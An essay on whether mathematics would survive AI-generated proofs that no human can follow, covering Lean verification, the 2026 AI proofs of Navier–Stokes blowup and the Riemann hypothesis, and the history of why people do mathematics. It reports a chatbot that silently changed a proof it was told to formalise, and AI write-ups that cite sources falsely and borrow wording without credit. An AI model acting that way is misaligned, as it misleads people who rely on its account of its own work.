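# Whether people would still pursue mathematics if AI produced proofs no human could follow

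## The question and the terms it needs

Mathematicians settle questions by proof, and for most of the subject's history somebody had to understand a proof before anyone could trust it. In August 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the field might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. Three months later, an AI produced such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code that computers have checked and no person has read in full. Would people still do mathematics if such proofs became the normal way to establish a theorem?

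### Written proofs and formal proofs

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved, as the Riemann hypothesis was for 167 years. A proof derives the statement from axioms (the assumptions that mathematics starts from) and from earlier theorems. It covers every case, which no amount of testing examples can do.

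In practice, a proof is prose with formulas in it, written for readers with the right training. For example, we can prove that if n is even, then m × n is even for every whole number m. Since n is even, it equals k + k for some whole number k, so m × n equals mk + mk. The reader has to supply the fact that multiplication distributes over addition, which the proof leaves out. Research papers leave out much more, and some mistakes in them go unnoticed by everyone.

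A formal proof is written in a logical language, in enough detail that a program called a proof assistant can check every step down to the axioms and the rules of logic. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems. People used to write formal proofs by hand, which was laborious. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now do most of the work of translating proofs into formal language.

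The small proof about even numbers looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem times_even (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]; ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement: m and n are natural numbers, h is the assumption that n is even, and the conclusion is that m * n is even. The other lines are the proof. In Mathlib, "even" means "equal to k + k for some k", so the second line takes such a k from the assumption and records the equation n = k + k under the name hk. The third line gives m * k as the number that, added to itself, equals m * n. The last line replaces n by k + k and uses the routine `ring` to do the remaining algebra.

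### What the checker guarantees

Lean turns those lines into a chain of elementary logical steps, and a small program at its centre, the kernel, checks each step against the rules. If `k` replaces `m * k` in the third line, Lean rejects the proof, because m × n is not in general k + k. Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that if the surrounding software produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. The kernel will also reject an invalid proof written by an AI, however unreliable the AI is.

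The kernel cannot check whether the first line matches what its author meant. People have to do that, and it is easy to get wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard gives a one-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

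That slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true and provable but not the intended one is more dangerous. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down something complicated and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Less dramatic mismatches also occur. OpenAI released about 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and by Buzzard's count the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did).

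How much a person has to read varies widely. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is about twenty lines on top of Mathlib, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains clause by clause. For Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) gives a figure of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project. The recent AI-made formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard, writing on Xena, had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. So people can lose their understanding of what a theorem states as well as of why it is true.

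A passing check also does not show that a written proof accompanying the code is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a bad proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked it to put that argument into Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the resulting valid proof.

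The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, that Lean accepted only because its kernel missed a check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that the file also passed a week-old version of an independent kernel because of a second, unrelated bug. The developers had a fix one hour after the bug report. Since October, Lean has come with four more kernels, one of which has a formal proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false theorem could still get past all of these programs, but that seems much less likely than a referee missing an error in a long written paper.

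Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, separates three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works, and whether the formal statement is the one people meant. None of these concerns whether the steps in between mean anything to a mathematician. Schiller was answering a critic who had found, inside the Riemann proof, a supposedly geometric condition that the code defines as "true". An idle step like that doesn't make a valid derivation invalid, but it does mean that a proof can pass every check while some of its parts express no idea.

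### What "no human could follow" can mean

People use the phrase for three rather different situations, and the prospects for human mathematicians are different in each.

The mildest case is the unread proof, which people could follow with enough time but nobody has yet read through, because too few experts are available. The Erdős problems database, a website of open problems, already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. Tao notes that no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and that in several cases the submitters say they are not qualified to do so.

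An unreadable proof is one that a program has checked but that is too long or too tangled for any person to follow in a lifetime. Such proofs predate current AI systems. In 2016 a computer search showed that if you colour the whole numbers in two colours, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² must share a colour. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, put the certificate for that result at roughly 200 terabytes. They also suggest that about a thousand elementary steps an hour is a generous reading speed for formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has hundreds of millions of steps, and reading two hundred million at that speed would take a century of full-time work.

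Yet the Kepler conjecture also has a written proof of a few hundred pages, which is difficult but possible for people to follow. "Unreadable" therefore describes a particular proof, and the same theorem may have another that people can read. Finding one is part of what mathematicians call digestion, which means explaining, simplifying and absorbing a proof after a person or a machine has found it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted proofs announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, from a human-readable paper down to bare Lean code.

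A theorem might also be beyond human understanding even with the best explanation anyone could give. Logic offers some support for this. If, for some fixed set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, you could calculate from the length of any theorem an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide whether a statement is a theorem by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program can exist. So no such limit can be calculated, and some fairly short theorems have only absurdly long proofs from those axioms.

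Yu and Jia appeal to related results when they suggest that mathematics may split into a part people can understand and a part they cannot. This inference is shaky because the theorems whose existence the results guarantee may be ones nobody would ever ask about, and because adding stronger axioms can shorten a proof dramatically. A long machine proof does not settle the open question of whether any theorem mathematicians care about is permanently beyond their understanding.

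### What "still pursued" can mean

The other half of the question, whether people would still pursue mathematics, is just as ambiguous. It could mean whether people or machines will still produce theorems, whether anyone will still pay people to do research, or whether people will do mathematics at all, paid or not.

Whether people still pursue arithmetic depends on whether pursuing it means producing results, earning a living from it or doing it as a pastime. Well into the twentieth century "computer" was a job, and observatories and armies employed people to work out tables by hand. Machines now do far more calculation than those people ever did, and nobody earns a living from long division. A few enthusiasts still compete at mental arithmetic for sport.

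The same confusion appears in the debate about mathematics. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss the suggestion that mathematicians should "keep playing", as chess and Go players did after machines beat them. They see something right in it, but call it an "unnecessary retreat" for mathematics. The suggestion bears only on whether people would do mathematics at all, and gives universities no reason to hire them.

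### Pure mathematics, applied mathematics and understanding

People pursue pure mathematics for its own interest, with no use in view, and applied mathematics to solve problems that arise outside the subject. A problem's topic is a poor guide to why people work on it. Engineers and weather forecasters rely daily on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One of the most famous problems about these equations is whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed. A few days before OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a version of this problem, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer would not radically change how anyone models the weather or the climate. The problem is therefore mostly pure, even though its equations came from physics.

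Understanding a theorem means knowing why it is true well enough to explain it, adapt it and use its ideas elsewhere. For example, someone who understands the even-number proof can see that the argument does not depend on the number two. If n is a sum of seven equal whole numbers, so is m × n, for the same reason. Lean's approval of the four-line proof does not include this observation, and a person could run the check without noticing it.

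As a stricter test, Tao proposes that authors should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their result. De Toffoli and Duede similarly distinguish "logical" proof, which has to pass a mechanical check, from "intelligible" proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can understand and pass on. In the past, a proof was nearly always both, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without first seeing some of the ideas that made it work. An AI system can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. At the extreme, it would resemble an oracle, an imagined device that correctly labels any mathematical statement true or false without giving reasons.

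How much that matters depends on why people do mathematics in the first place. Five motives have kept the subject going, and they may not all need a proof that someone can follow:

- Use: people outside mathematics need its results to build, predict and calculate things.
- Understanding: mathematicians want to know why a statement is true.
- Credit: whoever proves a theorem first earns a reputation for it.
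- Enjoyment: working on a problem can be a pleasure whether or not the answer is already known.
- Paid posts: universities and other employers pay people to do research and to teach.

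## How unreadable the AI proofs of 2026 are, and whether that lasts

If people do mathematics for reasons that depend on being able to follow a proof, those reasons are threatened much less by AI proofs that are unreadable for a few weeks than by ones that stay unreadable. By early December, two mathematicians had rewritten the Navier–Stokes proof, one of the two most famous AI proofs of 2026, in a simpler form. The other, the Riemann proof, had shrunk to a fraction of its original length, though nobody could yet explain it from beginning to end.

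### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time, or "blow up". According to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text. OpenAI had put separate groups of agents on the four versions of the prize problem, but *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that OpenAI's papers describe no method.

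Readers could not rely on the Lean code to confirm that the text was correct, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the only way to find out whether the 166 pages are right is to read them.

Other researchers began using the result within weeks. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates an older exact solution of the equations in the variables of OpenAI's construction. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) lists some of the construction's properties and studies flows that share them when the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smooth. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) is about which forces make a flow blow up, and an OpenAI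 model helped develop and check its arguments. Much of this work can be done with the theorems and formulas in OpenAI's text, without following why every step holds.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University set out to follow the proof itself. Their first paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), came out in September as a "readable and accessible version" of half of the argument, with a companion for the other half. They claimed no original mathematics. On 27 November they released *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which is self-contained and changes the argument substantially.

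The construction starts with a swirling flow, symmetric about an axis, that shrinks towards a point and speeds up without limit. This flow does not quite obey the equations. An outside force could make up the difference, but that force would become infinite. So the proof adds rapid oscillations to the flow, chosen so that their average effect cancels the troublesome part of the mismatch. The rest of the mismatch is smooth, and the proof uses it as the outside force.

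In OpenAI's version, each round of corrections to the oscillations leaves an error for the next round to deal with. Lei and Ren replace these rounds with a fixed-point problem. Over each small range of scales, they look for a correction that a certain procedure leaves unchanged, and prove that one exists. They also cut three stages from the construction of the background flow. They keep two ideas that they credit to OpenAI, including the conditions under which two families of oscillations can do the cancelling.

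The new paper is simpler, but it still runs to more than a hundred pages. Two people needed only eleven weeks to take the construction apart, identify the ideas that mattered and find easier substitutes for some of the rest. So the proof was readable all along, though it was still unread in September. It may even meet a standard that Gamburd quotes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed in August that a machine's methods should, with hindsight, "come to seem beautiful and natural". Gamburd thought the 166 pages had yet to be put to that test.

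People understand some AI-assisted proofs from the start. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same family of problems with machine assistance, though who deserves credit for what is in dispute. A person had steered the work behind their August result, and Gamburd relates that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

### The October release

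In October OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of them produced with a single prompt each, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. The difficulty here was the number of proofs. When one prompt yields a finished paper, there may be nobody who has struggled with the problem and can explain the argument to others.

These proofs were far easier to check than to understand. Neal McBurnett writes in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) that he downloaded all the formal proofs in the release and confirmed that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". Tao had predicted in August that verified AI proofs would pile up faster than anyone could write them up readably, and called the result "proof indigestion".

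If each of the 377 results took two specialists eleven weeks, as the Navier–Stokes proof did, the total would be about 160 person-years. Most would need much less, and the world has tens of thousands of research mathematicians, so they could read all the results if they wanted to. Many will probably stay unread because nobody cares enough about the answer.

### The Riemann proof as it first appeared

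Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files, known as modules, containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude, Anthropic's AI, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He acknowledges in the note that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

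The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and documented them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Every module compiled, and an independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

A person reading one line a minute, forty hours a week, would need about 145 years to read the code, so this version of the proof was unreadable. The code is also tangled. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a website that maps the archive, shows a chain of 203 modules, each relying on the next. Quanta quoted the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Few people, if any, know all of that well enough to read even a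 short version of the proof.

The theorem may not need such a long proof. Alpöge expected from the start that others would simplify the argument massively. In the note, he blames the difficulty on missing concepts: "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment".

### How far people have got with it

The first big simplification took five days. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and the readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition with six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

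At a line a minute, a person working full time would need under eight months to read the compact edition and two and a half years to read the readable one. By that crude measure, in less than a week the Riemann proof went from being too long for anyone to read to being readable, though nobody had read it. The measure is crude because a line of compressed code can do a great deal, which is presumably why the edition meant for people is four times as long.

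Other people have tried to chart the argument. The website that maps the archive sorts the modules by area of mathematics, using a classifier that matches a language model's reading only about half the time. It also marks where each step of Alpöge's timeline seems to appear in the code, following a volunteer's blueprint based on name searches and partial reading. The site calls the blueprint "one reader's interpretation". Bartosz Naskręcki has built an interactive atlas with links to individual lines of Lean. These tools help a reader find the code for a given idea, but they don't explain why the idea works.

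Experts can now describe the overall strategy, which extends a method Pafnuty Chebyshev used in the 1850s to estimate how common primes are. A whole number other than zero has size at least 1, so a number that many primes divide has to be large. For example, there are 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, where 20! means 1 × 2 × … × 20. Every prime between 10 and 20 divides the top of this fraction but not the bottom, so it divides 184,756. The product of those primes, 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189, therefore cannot be more than 184,756. The number of ways to choose n things from 2n is always less than 4ⁿ, so the same argument limits how many primes can lie between n and 2n.

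The new proof replaces the single whole number with large families of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, and the number's size with a kind of volume. It finds an upper and a lower bound for this volume. Comparing the two bounds limits how far the primes can stray from their expected distribution, and this limit is tight enough to give the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which is to build the forms through a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one such form into another.

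The gap is in the middle of the proof, where someone must show that the bounds hold. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. He has since produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. A 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which Claude drafted, also lists steps it takes on trust, McBurnett reports. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Kevin Buzzard told a reporter on about the fourth day.

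Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

One development suggests that mathematics can progress before people fully understand the proofs involved. Within ten days of the announcement, a company called Axiom extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of other number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct. Using a proof's ideas elsewhere is normally good evidence that somebody understands it, but McBurnett says that AI did much of the work here, and that this happened before any person could explain the original proof in full.

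### Masullo's human-written draft

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it, and his colleague Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, as Torres recounts.

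The draft is not a proof as it stands. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that are false as printed. They also found that everything depends on a single step, and that proving it would amount to proving the Riemann hypothesis, according to McBurnett. Conrad has said the draft needs major revisions before anyone can judge whether the approach could work.

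People can read Masullo's pages, but an expert spent months on them without reaching a verdict on whether they were correct. Reaching a verdict on the AI proof took a day, though the proof still hasn't been fully explained.

### How well AI writes up its own proofs

The best evidence on this comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four systems on ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning the referees considered it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. One solution took a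 new approach that impressed them.

The organisers asked the referees to give the most weight to correctness, but also to comment on the writing and the citations. The referees repeatedly complained that the systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments" and no justification. Some solutions cited papers for results that those papers do not contain. Several solutions to one problem borrowed wording, and even labels, from an earlier paper by the problem's author without mentioning it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

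By October the systems had become better at proving. In the third batch, an academic system called ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The other three systems got four, three and none. These scores measure only correctness. First Proof evaluates exposition and attribution separately, according to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

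These tests probably make AI look better at explaining its hardest work than it is. A reader is unlikely to get lost in an eight-page argument, and the referees were specialists who already had a human solution to compare it with. The Riemann proof was longer, and there was no human solution to compare it with.

### Whether better provers will become better explainers

Gamburd expects AI proofs to become less readable because of how companies train the systems. The most important reward in mathematics is the proof checker's verdict, and a checker accepts legible and illegible proofs alike. Gamburd argues that readers' opinions are not a reward at all. Training therefore does not favor proofs that people can follow, and Gamburd predicts that the systems will soon produce some that nobody could understand in a lifetime.

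Tao is more hopeful. He calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" and makes much the same complaint as the First Proof referees, but he thinks systems able to do research-level mathematics would also get considerably better at explaining it. He warns that exposition is a fuzzier target than verification, and that systems can be optimized for it too heavily. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of where it was difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. If an AI system removed these signs to make the text more pleasant to read, the proof could become hard to learn from.

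Gamburd's premise seems too strong. AI companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and those answers could include explanations of proofs. But very few people can judge an explanation of the Riemann proof, and less expert raters may prefer the slick text that Tao worries about.

Companies can also reward shortness without any raters. If an AI system cuts a thousand lines from a formal proof, a program can confirm that the rest still proves the theorem, so the system can keep cutting until it finds nothing more to remove. This may be why the Riemann proof shrank so quickly while the explanations of it still have gaps. But shortness is only a rough proxy for readability, and a system optimized for shortness alone would produce something like the compact edition, not the one meant for readers.

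Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whose essay on the future of mathematics McBurnett discusses, picture AI agents turning a vast library of machine-found results into a form people can use, with mathematicians interpreting it. (Etingof has consulted for Anthropic since July and says he already held these views.) The guides to the Riemann proof are a modest start. AI systems drafted them quickly, but a mathematician had to direct the work, and the drafts leave out the hardest part of the argument. These limits are weak evidence about what later systems will do. For now, AI is more useful for helping an expert explain a proof than for explaining it alone.

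### Whether some proofs have to be unreadable

Better explanations would help little if a theorem had no proof short enough to read. Church and Turing's result implies that such theorems exist for any fixed set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and we can construct one using the kind of self-referring sentence that Kurt Gödel invented.

Take a formal system S that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and assume that it is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Let N be 10¹⁰⁰, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, and his method lets us write the following sentence in the language of S:

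> G: "G has no proof in S with fewer than N symbols."

G itself is fairly short, because it takes only a few symbols to describe N.

Suppose S had a proof of G with fewer than N symbols. Checking a proof is mechanical, and S can carry out any particular check of this kind, so S could also prove the statement "G has a proof with fewer than N symbols". But that is the opposite of G, and a consistent system cannot prove both a statement and its opposite. Therefore G has no proof in S with fewer than N symbols, which is what G states, so G is true.

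S can nevertheless prove G, because there are only finitely many strings of fewer than N symbols, and a proof can consist of checking that each one is not a proof of G. But by the previous argument, any proof of G in S needs at least N symbols, which is too many for anyone to store, let alone read.

Adding the single axiom "S is consistent" to S gives a stronger system. The argument that G is true used only arithmetic and the consistency of S, so this system can carry it out directly. The resulting proof is of manageable length, and making N much larger hardly lengthens it. For instance, replacing 10¹⁰⁰ by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ adds one digit wherever the exponent appears. In 1936 Gödel announced a general result of this kind, that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any given computable function.

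G is a statement about its own proofs, built to have no short one, so it isn't evidence that the theorems mathematicians care about, such as those about primes or fluids, lack short proofs too. A theorem whose proofs in one system are unreadable can still have a good explanation from outside that system. G's proofs in S are impossibly long, but a single paragraph shows why G is true.

The logician Harvey Friedman found examples closer to ordinary mathematics. They are statements about finite trees (branching diagrams) whose proofs in certain weak systems are also too long to write down. But they have short proofs from the usual axioms of set theory, which mathematicians already accept. Gödel's argument doesn't rule out a natural theorem with no readable proof from any axioms people find believable, but it doesn't make one likely either.

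The first Riemann proof was much longer than its axioms required. The 17-million-line version and the 76,000-line version rest on the same three standard axioms of Lean, so the saving came entirely from rewriting, not from a stronger system. Nobody knows how much further rewriting could shorten the proof. Showing that a proof is the shortest possible generally means ruling out every shorter one, which is hopeless even for proofs of a page or two.

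## Curiosity and practical use in the history of mathematics

Some people think mathematics has lasted four thousand years because rulers, merchants and armies always needed calculations, and that the rest of the subject developed as a by-product. Others think curiosity has always sustained it. In *Navigating the AI Crisis*, Aougab (2026) tells graduate students that they "don't really do mathematics because it is useful for the world", regardless of what they write in their grant applications. Aougab thinks they do it because they love it, as people have for millennia.

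If practical use explained why people have done mathematics, a proof that nobody could follow might be nearly as good as any other, but if curiosity explained it, such a proof would be worth very little. Both accounts conflate the motives of mathematicians with those of the people who paid them, and these have often differed.

### Babylonian schools

The oldest mathematics that clearly goes beyond practical need comes from Babylonian schools of about 1800 to 1600 BC. The pupils were training as scribes, who worked as accountants and surveyors as much as writers. In one of the literary works they copied, a senior scribe mocks a junior who cannot divide a plot of land and whose bad surveys turn brothers against each other.

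Some of the problems they solved were of no use to a surveyor. Robson (2007), in *Mathematics, metrology, and professional numeracy*, gives one about a trench with a base of 7½ square rods and a volume of 45 units, whose length and width add up to 6½ rods. The pupil has to find the length, width and depth. The depth is 45 ÷ 7½ = 6. To find the length and width, the usual method was to halve their sum (3¼), square it (10⁹⁄₁₆), subtract the area (3¹⁄₁₆) and take the square root (1¾). Adding this to 3¼ gives a length of 5 rods, and subtracting it gives a width of 1½. A surveyor would already have measured the length and width to find the area.

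Square roots were a favourite exercise in Babylonian schools, but Robson has never seen an institutional account from the period that called for one. Høyrup (2017), in the *Introduction* to a book on Babylonian algebra, estimates that teachers set problems of this type, which we would write as quadratic equations, for some 2,500 years before anyone had a possible application for them. Applications that pupils would recognise were still hard to find in the late 1970s, when a Danish teachers' union asked its members for one and received a single answer, about the counter on a cassette player.

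Teachers had some practical reasons to set such problems, which gave pupils practice in awkward arithmetic. But Høyrup also thinks they gave the scribes something to be proud of. In a passage included in LibreTexts' *The Second Purpose*, he explains that any bungler could multiply a length by a width. Finding the length and width from their sum and the area was more of an achievement, but it took problems with much more tangled data to make a pupil feel like a real scribe. Melville, in *The role of problem texts in Old Babylonian mathematics*, goes further and suggests that having arcane knowledge may have mattered more to the scribes than any use in teaching.

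More than a thousand years later, Babylonian calculators were still going beyond practical needs. Ossendrijver (2013), in *The Powers of 9 and Related Mathematical Tables from Babylon*, describes tables, mostly from 350 to 150 BC, with numbers of up to twenty-five digits in base 60. He calls this work number crunching, far beyond any practical application.

Usefulness explains why scribal schools existed and why families sent their sons to them, but not why the problems were so hard. Curiosity might explain the difficulty, but no scribe left a record of enjoying a problem or wondering about the answer. The best-supported motive is pride in a difficult skill. Robson also warns that the labels "pure" and "applied" are too crude for this material, since a problem about a trench could be an exercise in algebra.

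### Plato, Euclid's coin and Archimedes' contempt

Greek mathematicians were few (the historian Reviel Netz has guessed at about a thousand in the whole of antiquity), and many seem to have been men of leisure. The best contemporary statement about what mathematics was for is in Book VII of Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC. In it, Socrates plans the education of a city's rulers, who are to study mathematics from the age of twenty to thirty. Arithmetic has two uses for them, "military and philosophical", because a commander has to count troops and a philosopher has to learn to think about things that do not change. Socrates says they should not study it for the sake of buying and selling.

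In this passage, which people often cite as the founding defence of pure mathematics, Socrates also argues that mathematics is useful. He says that a little geometry is enough for pitching camp and that the real object of the subject is knowledge. But he wants that knowledge to turn the rulers' minds towards the good, and he expects them to govern better for it.

Plato also has Socrates exclaim at "how charming the science is". A few pages later, Socrates complains that solid geometry is in a poor state because no city honours it and the researchers have nobody to direct them. He adds that it keeps advancing anyway because people find it attractive. This is fair evidence that some Greeks did mathematics without pay or public esteem because they liked it.

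Two famous stories make the Greeks sound much more hostile to practical use. In one, a pupil who has just learned his first theorem asks Euclid what he will gain by it, and Euclid tells a slave to give him a small coin, since he must profit from what he learns. The story comes from an anthology that Stobaeus compiled in the fifth century AD, some seven hundred years after Euclid. Nothing in Euclid's surviving works confirms it or reveals his motives.

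The other story comes from Plutarch, who wrote about three centuries after Archimedes died in 212 BC. He claimed that Archimedes thought engineering ignoble and vulgar, and would not write about the machines he had built to defend Syracuse. Plutarch was a follower of Plato, and may have projected a Platonic attitude onto Archimedes. There is also evidence that Archimedes took mechanics seriously. Ancient writers mention a lost book of his on building a mechanical model of the heavens. In the *Method*, a surviving letter to Eratosthenes, he explains that he discovered some of his theorems by imagining slices of a figure hanging from a balance, and proved them geometrically afterwards. He would probably not have volunteered this if he had despised mechanics. The stories are better evidence of what later admirers wanted mathematicians to be like than of what Euclid or Archimedes thought.

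### Academies and navies

Before the late seventeenth century, hardly anyone in Europe could make a living from mathematical research. Pierre de Fermat, who revived number theory, was a lawyer. Gamburd quotes the mathematician André Weil, who judged that mathematics had sometimes brought its practitioners a reputation but seldom "honorable employment", and that this had changed radically by the time Leonhard Euler was born in 1707. The change came about because kings had founded academies of science and paid their members.

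The kings who supported mathematicians expected something in return. *Mathematics* (Fraser, 2008) describes how Jean d'Alembert, in his introduction to the French *Encyclopédie*, divided the subject into "pure" mathematics, such as geometry, algebra and calculus, and "mixed" mathematics, which included mechanics, astronomy, optics and the theory of chance. The great advances of the eighteenth century came in calculus and mechanics, which developed together. Number theory and probability advanced much less.

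Ship design was a typical mixed problem. In 1727 the Paris academy offered a prize for the best way to place the masts on a ship, and Euler, a young Swiss who had grown up far from the sea, received a commendation. He then wrote the two-volume *Scientia navalis* (1749) for the St Petersburg academy. In it, he worked out when a floating body rights itself after tilting. The British government later paid him £300 for his contribution to tables of the Moon, which sailors used to find longitude. In Berlin, where Frederick II of Prussia employed him for twenty-five years, he also advised on gunnery, canals and a state lottery.

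Euler also spent decades on Fermat's problems about whole numbers, as *The Age of Analysis and the French Revolution* describes. In December 1729 his friend Christian Goldbach asked him about Fermat's belief that every number in the sequence 3, 5, 17, 257, 65,537, … is prime. Each number is one more than a power of 2, and the exponent doubles every time (2¹ + 1, 2² + 1, 2⁴ + 1 and so on). Euler found that the next number, 2³² + 1 = 4,294,967,297, is 641 × 6,700,417. He later proved that any prime factor of this number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 64. The first primes that do so are 193, 257, 449, 577 and 641, so a person who knows the rule needs only five divisions to find the factor.

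No navy had asked for this number theory or could have used it, though cryptographers found a use for related work of Euler's two centuries later. Euler published it in the proceedings of the academy that employed him to do useful work. Fraser points out that the academies gave their members considerable freedom, and that a determined individual like Euler could pursue his own programme. In effect, the academies paid for all of a mathematician's work, including number theory as well as work on ships.

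Royal patrons did not always get useful results from the mathematicians they paid. Frederick the Great complained to Voltaire in 1778 that Euler had calculated the machinery for a fountain at the palace of Sanssouci and that it had failed to lift any water to the reservoir. The historian Michael Eckert has argued that the builders were to blame because they ignored Euler's advice about the pipes. By then Frederick had already replaced Euler with Joseph-Louis Lagrange, and he continued to pay for mathematicians.

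The eighteenth century offers the best evidence that those who paid for mathematics did so because it was useful, but poor evidence that usefulness was the only motive of the mathematicians they paid. The mathematicians' other motive wasn't always curiosity, as Lagrange shows. He was teaching at Turin's artillery school by the age of nineteen, and according to the biography *Lagrange, Joseph Louis*, he said that if he had had money, he would probably not have made mathematics his vocation.

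### Two predictions that mathematics was finished

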